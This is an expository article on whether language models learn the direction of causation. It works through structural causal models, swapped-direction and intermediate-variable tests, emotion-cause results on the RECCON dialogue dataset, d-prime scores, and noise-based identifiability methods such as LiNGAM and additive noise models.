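# Do language models learn the direction of causation, or only associations? Swapped-direction and intermediate-variable tests

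## Association, direction and intermediate variables

Two variables are associated when knowing the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. For example, countries with more breeding storks tend to have more human births, and weather stations at higher altitudes tend to record lower temperatures. An association does not show the causal direction, meaning which variable, if either, is the cause and which is the effect. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word of a text, and they write fluently about what causes what. Fluency alone is poor evidence that a model has learned causal directions, because a model that had learned only associations would give the same answers to many questions. Researchers therefore look for questions that the two kinds of model would answer differently. A swapped-direction test gives a model a true cause-effect pair and the same pair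 reversed. An intermediate-variable test gives it a cause and an effect that the cause produces only through a third variable.

### Why a table of probabilities has no direction

Altitude and temperature are the opening example of Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*. Altitude affects temperature, and anyone who knows what the two columns of figures measure can see as much. Take that knowledge away and the direction is much harder to find. Let X be 1 for a station on high ground and 0 for one on low ground, let Y be 1 for a cold climate and 0 for a mild one, and suppose (with made-up figures) that the stations divide like this:

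| | Cold (Y = 1) | Mild (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Low (X = 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each inner cell is a joint probability, which can be factored in two ways. Half the stations are high and 80% of the high ones are cold, so P(X)P(Y | X) gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the top left cell. Also, 60% of the stations are cold and two thirds of the cold ones are high, so P(Y)P(X | Y) gives 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The other three cells work out in the same way. Both factorizations hold for any table of joint probabilities, so neither is evidence that altitude produces temperature or the reverse.

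*Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) proves that, for any joint distribution of two discrete variables X and Y, one can build a causal model that runs from X to Y and another that runs from Y to X, each with random noise independent of the cause, and both reproduce that distribution exactly. Correlation is also symmetric, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) point out in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, but an effect of X on Y does not in general imply an effect of Y on X.

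### Intervention and structural causal models

The two stories differ in what happens under an intervention, written do(X = 1), which forces X to take the value 1 without otherwise altering the system. Here it means moving every station up a mountain. If altitude affects temperature (X → Y), the moved stations will be cold as often as the stations that were already high, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8. If temperature affected altitude instead (Y → X), moving the stations would not change the climate, and the probability would stay at 0.6, the overall share of cold stations. The same would be true if some third variable produced both. Mooij and colleagues define X as a cause of Y if the distribution of Y under do(X = x) differs from its distribution under do(X = x′) for some pair of values x and x′.

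A structural causal model is a set of equations from which one can compute such results. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write one equation per variable,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents") and Uᵢ is a noise term, the part of the variable that its listed causes do not determine. The model also includes a probability distribution for the noise terms. Researchers usually assume that these are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes. The sign := marks an assignment, so nobody may turn the equation round as they could in ordinary algebra.

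The weather table has a model in each direction. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

- X → Y: set X to 1 if U₁ is below 0.5, then set Y to 1 if U₂ is below 0.4 + 0.4X.
- Y → X: set Y to 1 if U₂ is below 0.6, then set X to 1 if U₁ is below 1/4 + (5/12)Y.

Both programs generate the table above. Intervening on X means replacing its rule with X := 1. In the first program, the rule for Y contains X, so the chance of cold becomes 0.8. In the second program, the rule for Y does not contain X, so the intervention has no effect on Y.

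### Three variables

Three variables can form three basic patterns in which arrows connect B to both A and C, but no arrow connects A and C. In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through the intermediate variable B. In a common cause, A ← B → C, B affects both A and C. For example, a country's land area may raise both its stork numbers and its births. In a common effect, A → B ← C, A and C both affect B. For example, a flat battery and a broken starter motor can each keep a car from starting.

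A worked chain shows what an intermediate variable does to the correlations. Let A be rainfall, B the wetness of a road and C the braking distance of cars on it, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1:

A := U_A
B := 0.8A + U_B
C := 0.8B + U_C

U_B and U_C each have variance 0.36, so B and C each have a total variance of 1. A and B correlate at 0.8, and so do B and C. The geneticist Sewall Wright published a rule in 1921 for finding correlations such as the one between A and C, and Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, recommends it for small problems like this one. The rule consists of multiplying the coefficients along each path between the two variables, leaving out paths that run through a common effect, and adding the products. Only one path joins A to C, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

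That is a strong association, and nothing in the number 0.64 betrays that it is indirect. The partial correlation does. It measures how far A and C still go together among cases with the same value of B:

(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0 / 0.36 = 0.

On roads of equal wetness, the rainfall gives no further help in predicting the braking distance.

In a rival model, A acts on C directly, with a coefficient of 0.64, and B is just another effect of A. The correlation between A and C is again 0.64. Even an experiment that changes A can't distinguish this model from the chain, because raising A by one unit raises C by 0.64 on average in both. The models do differ in how B relates to the other variables. In the rival model, B and C correlate at only 0.51, and the partial correlation of A and C given B is about 0.45 instead of zero. An experimenter could also hold B fixed by intervention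 and then change A, in which case C would change in the rival model but not in the chain. Mooij and colleagues base their definition of a direct cause on this procedure. A is a direct cause of C, with respect to a given set of variables, if changing A changes the distribution of C while every other variable in the set is held fixed at some value. The choice of set matters because rainfall becomes a direct cause of braking distance if wetness is left out.

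Some algorithms look for causal structure in data by starting with a link between every pair of variables and deleting a link whenever the pair turns out to be independent given some of the others. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) surveys this approach. The algorithms can delete a link that should stay. If the rainfall chain also had a direct effect of A on C of −0.64, the two paths would cancel exactly, and A and C would be uncorrelated even though A is a direct cause of C. The algorithms rely on an assumption called faithfulness, which excludes such coincidences.

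Conditioning on B distinguishes a chain from a direct link, but it does not show which way the chain's arrows point. If B is instead a common cause, with A := 0.8B + U_A and C := 0.8B + U_C, all three correlations are the same as before, and the correlation between A and C given B is still zero. The reversed chain, A ← B ← C, also gives these values. In all three graphs, A and C are dependent but become independent given B, and no other independence holds. Graphs that imply the same independencies are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests cannot distinguish them, however much data there is. Interventions can, because raising A by one unit raises C by 0.64 in the chain A → B → C but does not change C in the other two graphs.

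A common effect produces a different pattern. Batteries and starter motors fail independently of each other, but among cars that will not start, a good battery makes a broken starter much more likely. In the linear case, if A and C are uncorrelated and each correlates at 0.6 with their common effect B, the same formula gives a partial correlation of −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56. No chain or common cause makes A and C independent overall but dependent given B, so here observation alone can show the direction of the arrows. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) cites Verma and Pearl's general rule that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same common effects whose causes are not linked to each other.

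People find intermediate variables difficult as well. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which about two thirds of participants consistently picked the right causal model when the choice depended on recognizing that holding an intermediate variable fixed blocks the influence of the cause. In another experiment, by the psychologist Bob Rehder, participants judged an effect more likely when the remote cause was present, even though he had told them the value of the variable in between. One explanation is that they assumed other causes that he hadn't mentioned. Someone told that jogging improves fitness and reduces weight may reasonably think of cycling, which does both, and so expect fitness and weight loss to go together even among people who jog equally. The same doubt applies to any test of a language model that uses familiar variables, because an answer that seems to ignore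 the intermediate variable may reflect a real second path that the test's designers left out.

### Where a language model could get a direction

*Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages in which developers train a language model. In pretraining, the longest stage, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters over a huge body of text so that the network gives a higher probability to each next word, given all the words before it. Developers then fine-tune the model on worked examples of particular tasks, and often train it further on people's judgments of its answers. Pretraining does not explicitly require causal reasoning. Next-word prediction factorises the probability of a text into P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) and so on, following the order of the words. This can differ from the order of cause and effect, as in "The road was closed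 because a tree had fallen", which puts the effect first.

A language model could still learn the direction of causation from text. The symmetry of the weather table applies to data on X and Y alone, but text also contains statements about which way the influence runs, written by people who ran the experiments or know how the world works. Wu and colleagues adopt a well-known sceptical description of language models as "causal parrots", which recite causal statements from their training text without understanding them. Even a model that only recites would get the direction right for any pair that people write about often. Ambuehl and colleagues, by contrast, cite a 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt that any agent able to generalise well across a wide enough family of changed conditions must have learned a causal model, at least implicitly. The proof applies to a given language model only if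 it generalises that well, which has to be tested by experiment.

There are four places from which a model could take the direction it gives in an answer:

1. Remembered statements. Training text says in countless ways that smoking causes lung cancer, and a model can reproduce this with no reasoning at all. Such memory may depend on the order of the words. Wu and colleagues show GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, failing to give the line of the American anthem that comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" and offering the line after it instead. It is a single example from an old model.
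2. The wording and order of the text before the answer. "Because", "led to" and the tense of a verb all indicate direction, and so, less reliably, does the order in which a story mentions two events.
3. Premises from which the model can reason. Told that A and C are independent, that each correlates with B, and that there are no hidden variables, a reader can work out that B is the common effect, whatever the letters stand for.
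4. Numerical data. With three or more variables, independence tests narrow down the possible graphs. With two, passive measurements give a direction only under extra assumptions, for instance about the noise. Results of an intervention need no such help.

A correct answer could come from any of these, so an experimenter has to rule some of them out. Replacing familiar variables with invented names, for example, rules out remembered statements but not the other three.

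### The two tests in general form

For a swapped-direction test, a researcher collects pairs in which X causes Y and Y does not cause X. The second condition needs checking because some causes run both ways. For example, warming melts sea ice, and losing that ice adds to the warming because ice reflects sunlight. The model then judges "X causes Y" (the positive pair) and "Y causes X" (the negative pair). A model with only symmetric associations would accept both equally often. The key measure is discrimination, which is how much more often the model accepts positive pairs than negative ones. If it accepts 90% of positive pairs and 85% of negative pairs, discrimination is 5 percentage points. On an even mix of the two, that model is right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some researchers instead ask the model which of the two variables is the cause. This removes the effect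 of a general tendency to say yes, though the model may still favour whichever variable the question mentions first.

An intermediate-variable test starts from a chain A → B → C and asks about A and C. An indirect cause is still a cause, so a model that answers yes to "Does A cause C?" is right. Rain, for example, does lengthen braking distances. The question must therefore be whether A directly causes C, and it must make clear that B is one of the variables under consideration. The pairs A → B and B → C then serve as positives and A → C as the negative.

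A model could also score well on this second design by accepting strong associations and rejecting weaker ones, because in a linear chain like the one above, the outer pair never correlates more strongly than either inner pair (0.64 against 0.8 and 0.8). A careful test therefore also includes weak direct links, with a correlation of 0.5 for example, alongside strong indirect ones. A model that relies on strength alone will reject the direct links and accept the indirect ones.

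## Swapped and indirect pairs in emotional dialogue

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on everyday conversations. In *How to Enhance Causal Discrimination of Utterances*, they reported that language models of the time accepted reversed and indirect pairs almost as often as true ones. They concluded that the models could tell which remarks belonged together but not which had caused which, and they used the result to argue for their own model, which was built around noise terms. Their counts suggest that the models were bad at judging direction, but it is harder to tell whether the models had learned only associations.

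### The task and the data

An utterance is one speaker's turn in a conversation. Emotion-cause pair extraction is the task of finding the utterances that express an emotion and, for each one, the utterance that caused it. Suppose one friend says she is getting married and the other answers with delight. The answer expresses happiness and the announcement caused it, so a system should return the pair announcement → answer.

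The conversations came from RECCON, a dataset that Poria, Majumder and colleagues built from two older collections and described in *Recognizing Emotion Cause in Conversations* (2020). Of its 1,122 dialogues, 1,106 come from DailyDialog, a set of written English conversations about daily life, and 16 from IEMOCAP, a set of acted scenes. Each utterance in both collections already had an emotion label. Two students read each emotional utterance with the whole dialogue and marked the words that "sufficiently represent" the causes of its emotion. A third annotator settled disagreements. Agreement on which utterances were causes had a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

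A pair cannot be reversed if one utterance contains both the emotion and its cause, as when a complaint also states the grievance. Chen and colleagues count 5,380 pairs in the DailyDialog part, and Poria and colleagues found the same number of causes in an utterance before the emotional one (2,851 of them in the utterance just before it). In all the reversible pairs, therefore, the cause comes in an earlier utterance than the emotion.

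### Counts on 200 samples

Chen and colleagues first tested seven models on 200 samples from RECCON. Two were OpenAI's large language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they prompted. Two were the base and large versions of RoBERTa, a much smaller network from 2019 that turns text into vectors. The other three were specialised systems for emotions and their causes. RANK-CP ranks candidate pairs, ECPE-2D compares every utterance with every other in a grid, and EGAT passes information between utterances along a graph that records who is speaking.

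For the reversal test, the researchers counted the samples in which a model extracted the true pair and those in which it reversed the pair. For the indirect test, they used chains A → B → C in which the annotators had linked A to B and B to C but not A to C.

| Model | True pair | Reversed pair | A → B | B → C | A → C (indirect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 112 | 102 | 114 | 108 | 109 |
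| GPT-4 | 127 | 114 | 105 | 111 | 103 |
| RoBERTa | 95 | 97 | 91 | 94 | 83 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 97 | 91 | 101 | 105 | 106 |
| RANK-CP | 142 | 125 | 129 | 147 | 131 |
| ECPE-2D | 151 | 153 | 138 | 142 | 146 |
| EGAT | 166 | 154 | 139 | 157 | 148 |

GPT-4 accepted 63.5% of the true pairs and 57% of the reversed ones. RoBERTa and ECPE-2D accepted slightly more reversed pairs than true ones. On the chains, EGAT accepted the indirect pair in 148 samples, exactly the average of its counts for the two direct links.

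The indirect counts are odd even for a model that has learned only associations, which should accept the more weakly linked outer pair less often than the inner pairs. Basic RoBERTa did, accepting the outer pair 83 times and the inner pairs 91 and 94 times. The large RoBERTa and ECPE-2D accepted the outer pair more often than either inner pair. These differences are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign in them that the models treated an indirect link as weaker.

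### Reversals, chains and common causes

A second comparison added four more models for emotions in conversation (DialogXL, RGAT, DECN and DAG-ERC). It also added common causes, where one utterance has two effects. The true pairs run from the cause to each effect, and the false pairs link the two effects to each other. Chen and colleagues describe the figures as the percentage of samples in which the model's prediction matched the pair. Each cell gives the figure for true pairs, the figure for false pairs and, in brackets, the first minus the second.

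| Model | Reversal | Chain | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.9 / 41.2 (+4.7) | 43.4 / 44.7 (−1.3) | 41.6 / 36.4 (+5.2) |
| GPT-4 | 49.3 / 46.2 (+3.1) | 48.9 / 43.7 (+5.2) | 47.7 / 48.1 (−0.4) |
| RoBERTa | 53.9 / 52.0 (+1.9) | 56.4 / 53.1 (+3.3) | 59.3 / 56.7 (+2.6) |
| RoBERTa (large) | 56.7 / 54.9 (+1.8) | 58.7 / 56.1 (+2.6) | 52.6 / 54.6 (−2.0) |
| RANK-CP | 61.7 / 62.5 (−0.8) | 63.4 / 61.5 (+1.9) | 65.9 / 63.7 (+2.2) |
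| ECPE-2D | 63.9 / 62.8 (+1.1) | 64.6 / 61.3 (+3.3) | 63.3 / 61.9 (+1.4) |
| DialogXL | 64.8 / 60.8 (+4.0) | 61.9 / 63.8 (−1.9) | 65.0 / 66.1 (−1.1) |
| EGAT | 68.7 / 64.3 (+4.4) | 68.8 / 64.8 (+4.0) | 66.2 / 64.3 (+1.9) |
| RGAT | 69.4 / 61.7 (+7.7) | 68.9 / 66.4 (+2.5) | 68.3 / 68.5 (−0.2) |
| DECN | 66.7 / 62.4 (+4.3) | 70.5 / 64.3 (+6.2) | 69.2 / 66.1 (+3.1) |
| DAG-ERC | 71.5 / 68.2 (+3.3) | 72.4 / 64.2 (+8.2) | 69.3 / 66.1 (+3.2) |

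On average, the true pairs lead by 3.2 points in the reversal test, 3.1 in the chain test and 1.4 in the common-cause test. The largest lead is 8.2 points, for DAG-ERC in the chain test. DAG-ERC also scores 68.2 on reversed pairs, which is surprising because its network passes information only from earlier utterances to later ones.

It is unclear what these percentages measure. A companion paper by Hang Chen and several of the same colleagues, *Learning a Structural Causal Model for Intuition Reasoning in Conversation* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), reports the same numbers for the models that the two papers share but calls them F1 scores. F1 combines recall (the share of true pairs that a model finds) with precision (the share of its accepted pairs that are true), so it is not an acceptance rate. A model would have an F1 of 50 if it accepted every true pair plus two false pairs for each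 true one, or if it accepted only a third of the true pairs and no false ones.

Some of the figures look like F1 scores. For each of the nine models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the true-pair figure in the reversal test is within three points of the model's overall F1 on the DailyDialog part of RECCON. GPT-4's two reversal figures, 49.3 and 46.2, nearly match its overall F1 scores on the two parts of RECCON, 49.32 and 46.29, though that may be chance. The counts on 200 samples do not have this problem, so they are a better basis for calculation.

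### The bungee jump and the first utterance

Chen, Liao and colleagues illustrate the reversal error with a short exchange. One speaker tells John that his vacation must have been exciting. John agrees and says that bungee jumping was one of the highlights. The first remark is labeled as the cause of the emotion in John's answer. Every model compared, except the researchers' own, also accepted John's answer as the cause of the first remark. The researchers attribute this to the models picking up only the similarity between the two utterances, which are both about an exciting experience.

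The example is ambiguous. John is excited because of the trip, and the first speaker's remark is about the same trip, so the trip could be a common cause of both utterances. A reader might also take John's answer to describe what the first speaker found exciting. The remark gave John an occasion to express his excitement, which is not quite the same as causing the excitement.

In the companion paper, Chen, Liao and colleagues also report that the models tended to link every utterance to the first one in the conversation. They call this a shortcut, since the first utterance in a chain influences all the later ones, at least indirectly. They saw the pattern in a grid of link strengths, with each row scaled to a fixed total. Part of the pattern may come from how the grid is built. If only earlier utterances can be causes, the first utterance is the only candidate for the second, one of two for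 the third and one of three for the fourth, so even a model with no preference would give it the most weight overall. The row for the fourth utterance is better evidence, because they say the correct causes there were the second and third utterances.

To get dialogues with known causes, the researchers had GPT-4 write conversations of four utterances between two alternating speakers. Each speaker had a fixed background. In one dialogue, a policeman is looking for a lost dog and a taxi driver has seen someone take a dog into his taxi. For each new utterance, the researchers gave GPT-4 the speaker's background and only the earlier utterances meant to cause it. In the simplest design, each utterance depends on the one before it. Each of three other designs adds one more link, from the first utterance to the third, from the second to the fourth, or from the first to the fourth.

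This method has an advantage over labeling by human readers, because an utterance that GPT-4 never saw cannot have directly influenced what it wrote. The positive labels are weaker, because many replies are stock phrases such as "thanks", which would fit almost any earlier remark, and nobody checked the dialogues by hand.

GPT-4 had an F1 of 57 on the simplest design and between 52 and 62 on the others. No model from outside the group scored above 66 on any design. A rule that links each utterance only to the one just before it would score 100 on the simplest design and 86 on the other three. The models' lower scores are better evidence of poor use of position than of how well they reason about causes.

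The researchers also counted wrong links from the second utterance to the fourth in the simplest design, where the influence passes through the third. GPT-4 made 225 such errors and DAG-ERC made 247. The researchers give no total, and both counts exceed the 200 dialogues in the test set, so the error rates can't be calculated. The same speaker produced both utterances from the same background, so that background is a common cause of both.

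### A score for discrimination

The gap between two acceptance rates depends partly on how ready a model is to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates readiness from discrimination with a score written d′ ("d prime"). Suppose that each pair gives the model some amount of evidence for a causal link. Over the true pairs the amounts follow a bell curve, and over the reversed pairs they follow another bell curve of the same width. The model accepts a pair whenever the evidence passes a fixed threshold. Then d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

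d′ = z(share of true pairs accepted) − z(share of reversed pairs accepted),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. Moving the threshold changes both acceptance rates but leaves d′ alone. A model with a d′ of 1, for example, might accept 69% of true pairs and 31% of reversed ones, or with a lower threshold 93% and 69%.

For GPT-4 on the 200 samples, z(0.635) is 0.345 and z(0.57) is 0.176, so d′ is about 0.17. For EGAT, z(0.83) is 0.954 and z(0.77) is 0.739, so d′ is about 0.22. RANK-CP has the highest d′, 0.23, while basic RoBERTa and ECPE-2D are just below zero. These values are very low. With a d′ of 0.17, GPT-4 would choose correctly between a true pair and a reversed one about 55% of the time.

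The same calculation shows that the true-pair counts mean little by themselves. EGAT found 71 more true pairs than basic RoBERTa (166 versus 95), but it also accepted 57 more reversed pairs, so most of its advantage comes from a lower threshold for accepting pairs.

With 200 samples, GPT-4's lead of 6.5 points could easily be luck. If the true and reversed pairs were separate random samples, the standard error of the difference would be 4.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +16 points. Researchers would need about 900 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size.

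This is only a guide, because the true and reversed pairs came from the same dialogues. The strength of the evidence depends on how often GPT-4 gave different verdicts on the two versions of a pair. If it did so in only 13 dialogues, always favouring the true direction, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about once in 4,000 times. If it did so in 100 dialogues, a lead of 13 for the true direction would mean little. The dividing line is about 40 dialogues, but we can't tell from the published counts how many there were.

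The GPT-4 result is compatible with zero, but its interval also includes a lead of 16 points, or a d′ of about 0.4, which would be a modest but useful sense of direction. True pairs lead for five of the seven models in the counts and for ten of the eleven in the later reversal test. These results are not independent, because the models share test dialogues and often design features, but they fit weak discrimination better than none.

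### Association or a habit of saying yes

A model that cannot distinguish true pairs from reversed pairs at all has not necessarily learned associations, because it might accept a large share of all pairs. GPT-4 accepted 57% of reversed pairs. If it had also accepted 57% of pairs of unrelated utterances, its answers would show almost no knowledge of which utterances belong together. If it had accepted only 5% of unrelated pairs, the 57% would be strong evidence that it had learned a link without a direction. Chen and colleagues do not report a rate for unrelated pairs, so we cannot tell from their tables which is the case.

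In an experiment by Poria and colleagues, RoBERTa learned to check whether two utterances came from the same dialogue, which is pure association. They had trained it to find the words that caused an emotion and to return nothing for a false pair. The false pairs in training combined utterances from two different dialogues. RoBERTa recognised new pairs of this kind almost perfectly, with an F1 of 99.98. On false pairs from a single dialogue, the F1 fell to 0.19, because it accepted nearly all of them.

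When the false pairs in training came from the same dialogue, RoBERTa did better. The F1 scores and pair counts that Poria and colleagues report for a simpler yes-or-no version of the task imply that it accepted about 59% of the labelled pairs and 9% of the unlabelled ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.6, so a model of this type can distinguish labelled from unlabelled pairs much better than one that accepts every pair.

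Huang, Zhao and Jin (2024) made a similar comparison for GPT-3.5 in *ECR-Chain*. They gave a 2023 version of the model four worked examples and asked it to pick out the causes of an emotion from the conversation so far. Their scores imply that it accepted about 70% of labelled pairs and 31% of unlabelled ones when it answered directly. When it first reasoned in writing about the theme of the conversation, the speaker's reaction, the speaker's appraisal of the situation and finally the stimulus, the rates fell to about 56% and 11%. Discrimination (d′) rose from about 1.0 to 1.4, and the model became much more reluctant to say yes.

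In the earlier reversal test, GPT-3.5 accepted 51% of the reversed pairs, compared with 31% of ordinary unlabelled pairs. This suggests that the association between the two utterances made the model more likely to accept the wrong direction, but the evidence is weak because the prompts and samples differed.

Some reversals may also come from the output format. Chen and colleagues write each pair with the emotion first and the cause second, the reverse of the order in which they usually occur. A language model asked to list pairs in this format could put some of them the wrong way round even if it had correctly identified which remark led to which. Asking in a full sentence which utterance caused the emotion would rule this out.

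### What the labels and the order of utterances allow

A reversed pair in RECCON is almost always a false pair, so it hardly matters for the reversal test that one utterance may have influenced another without being labeled as its cause. Poria and colleagues asked their annotators to look for causes in the whole dialogue, including the part after the emotional utterance, and they found only seven emotional utterances with a cause stated later. In one of them, a speaker expresses terror in the first utterance and explains in the third that someone is stalking them. The researchers discarded these later causes, partly because a system working during a live conversation could not see future turns.

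The chain test is less reliable because the annotators only had to mark enough text to represent the cause. An unmarked first utterance might still have directly influenced the third. In one case that Huang and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 named the labelled cause and two others, which the researchers regard as indirect background factors. The scoring counts these two as errors, although a person asked why the speaker felt that way might well mention them.

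*They Are Not the Same* (Pan, Xia and Chan, 2026) measured how often such cases arise by sorting 86,075 pairs from ConvECPE, another set of emotional conversations with cause labels, into causes, context and neither. Context means an utterance that helps to make sense of an emotion without triggering it. When a customer is frustrated about a returned package, for example, his earlier remark that he had already contacted the company is context. A language model proposed the new labels, and human auditors reviewed the difficult cases. Context made up 8.8% of the pairs that the original annotators had labelled as causal and 4.6% of those they had left unlabelled. About two thirds of the context pairs were at least three utterances apart. Context is likely to appear at the remote end of a chain, so the true error rate on indirect pairs is probably lower than the counts suggest.

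In every reversible pair, the cause comes before the effect in the dialogue, so a model could accept every true pair and reject every reversed one just by treating the earlier utterance as the cause. A perfect score on this reversal test would therefore not be evidence that a model understands emotions. The low scores do show that the models made little use of even this easy cue.

Training may explain part of this. In the standard version of RECCON, each false training pair combines an emotional utterance with an unlabelled one from the conversation up to that point. A model trained only on this version therefore gets no examples that teach it to reject a candidate cause from later in the dialogue. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no such training, so their results need another explanation, perhaps the prompt.

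### Later models

Work on emotion-cause pairs has continued with newer models, mostly without reversed pairs. Huang and colleagues, for instance, took candidate causes only from the emotional utterance itself or earlier ones. The closest experiment to a repeat of the reversal test appeared in July 2026 in *Generation or Judgement?*. Feng, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, on RECCON, then asked it a separate yes-or-no question about every ordered pair of utterances in the test dialogues.

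Llama accepted 66% of the 1,767 labelled pairs and 3.9% of the 27,466 unlabelled ones. The researchers report separate figures for candidate causes that came after the emotional utterance or more than four utterances before it. This group includes every reversed pair, because the supposed cause in a reversed pair comes later. Roughly a thousand of the group's 19,346 unlabelled pairs must be reversed, and Llama accepted only 64 pairs in the whole group, so it accepted at most about 6% of the reversed pairs. EGAT had accepted 77% in 2023. Llama's 66% includes utterances that cause their own emotion, which are easier to recognise, but the gap between 66% and 6% is still large.

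So a model can learn to reject reversed pairs in this dataset, but Llama may have done so without learning the direction of causation. The prompt numbered the utterances, and in the training data a later utterance was never the cause of an earlier one, so the model could have relied on order alone. The question also asked about a "non-neutral emotion", so when the original cause was a neutral remark, the model could reject the reversed pair because there was no emotion to explain. A better test would need pairs in which both utterances are emotional, and some true causes that the speakers mention only after expressing the emotion.

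Feng and colleagues also compared the scores behind the model's answers. Among nearby candidates in RECCON, the labelled cause scored higher than an unlabelled one in 88% of comparisons. In 28% of comparisons, it scored higher but both candidates stayed below the threshold for a yes, so counting yes answers misses this kind of knowledge. Some of the 2023 models may also have scored the true direction slightly higher than the reverse while accepting or rejecting both.

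Association still influences newer models' judgments. Pan and colleagues found that models trained on the original two-way labels gave higher scores, on average, to nearby false causes that shared words with the emotional utterance than to true causes that were far away. They then tried to predict the models' yes-or-no decisions without reading the utterances, using features such as distance, speaker, emotion labels, length and the number of shared words. Given one pair that a model had accepted and one that it had rejected, they could identify the accepted pair from these features about 84% of the time.

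No one appears to have rerun the reversal and chain tests of Chen and colleagues on a leading language model from 2025 or 2026. The near-equal rates come from the 2023 version of GPT-4 and smaller systems from the same period or earlier.

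## Adding noise terms to recover direction

To recover the direction that similarity alone cannot show, Chen and colleagues proposed to look at what remains of one utterance once the other has explained as much of it as it can. In their structural causal model of a conversation, each utterance is a weighted sum of its causes plus a noise term:

U_t = Σᵢ αᵢₜ Uᵢ + E_t

The sum runs over the utterances that caused U_t, and αᵢₜ is the strength of each influence. E_t stands for whatever else shaped U_t, such as the speaker's memory, experiences or desires. The model assumes that the noise terms of different utterances are independent. The statistical idea is sound, and researchers have used it on numerical data since the 2000s. It is much less clear that this idea explains the improvement Chen and colleagues report on dialogue.

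### Direction from residuals

Let Y and E be two independent coin tosses, each worth 1 or −1, and let X = Y + E, so that Y causes X. The four outcomes are equally likely:

| Y | E | X | X − Y | Y − X/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

To test the direction Y → X, we fit X from Y by least squares. The slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of Y, or 1/1 = 1. The residual (the part of X that the fit leaves unexplained) is X − Y, which equals E. E is 1 or −1 equally often whatever the value of Y, so the residual is independent of Y.

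Testing X → Y means fitting Y from X. The variance of X is 2, so the slope is 1/2 and the residual is Y − X/2. The residual is 0 when X is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when X is 0. It is uncorrelated with X, as least-squares residuals always are, but its size depends on X. The two are therefore dependent, and only the direction Y → X leaves independent noise.

Suppose Y and E are instead independent draws from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The slopes are still 1 and 1/2, and the backward residual is (Y − E)/2, which is uncorrelated with X = Y + E. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. Both directions therefore leave independent noise, and the residuals no longer show which one is true.

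### When noise identifies the direction

Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, proved that the Gaussian case is the exception among linear models. If the equations are linear, the graph has no loops, there are no hidden common causes and the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian, then enough data determine every arrow and every coefficient. Their method does not assume faithfulness, so it still works when the effects of two paths happen to cancel.

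Their method writes all the equations at once as x = Bx + e, where x lists the variables, B holds the coefficients and e lists the noise terms. Solving for x gives x = (I − B)⁻¹e, where I is the identity matrix. The observed variables are thus mixtures of independent sources, and a standard technique called independent component analysis can unmix them if the sources are non-Gaussian. This recovers the rows of I − B, but in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. Because the graph has no loops, only one ordering of the rows leaves no zeros on the main diagonal. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry fixes the scale. In the coin example, with Y listed before X, the result is

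I − B = [1 0; −1 1],

so B contains a single coefficient of 1, running from Y to X.

Curved relationships can also make the two directions distinguishable. In *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008) studied equations of the form y = f(x) + n, where the noise n is independent of x. They proved that, under mild smoothness conditions, an equation of the same form almost never fits in the reverse direction. If x and n are both Gaussian, a reverse equation exists only when f is a straight line.

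They tried the residual test on altitude and temperature at 349 German weather stations. A low p-value is evidence that the residual depends on the supposed cause, which counts against that direction. The p-value was 0.017 for altitude causing temperature and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the reverse, so the reverse direction fails far more clearly. But even the true direction would narrowly fail at the 2% threshold they used in their simulations, so the assumption of independent additive noise is only roughly right for these data.

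Linear Gaussian models can still reveal direction if every noise term has the same variance and there are no unobserved variables. Peters and Bühlmann (2012) proved in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* that the whole graph is recoverable under these conditions. In the Gaussian version of the example, the model Y → X has noise variances of 1 and 1. The reverse model needs a variance of 2 for X and 1/2 for the residual of Y, so it breaks the equal-variance assumption. This method infers direction from the size of the noise rather than its independence, so the result depends on the units. If X were rescaled to have a variance of 1, the same calculation would favour neither direction. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) gives a weaker condition that also covers some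 models with unequal noise variances.

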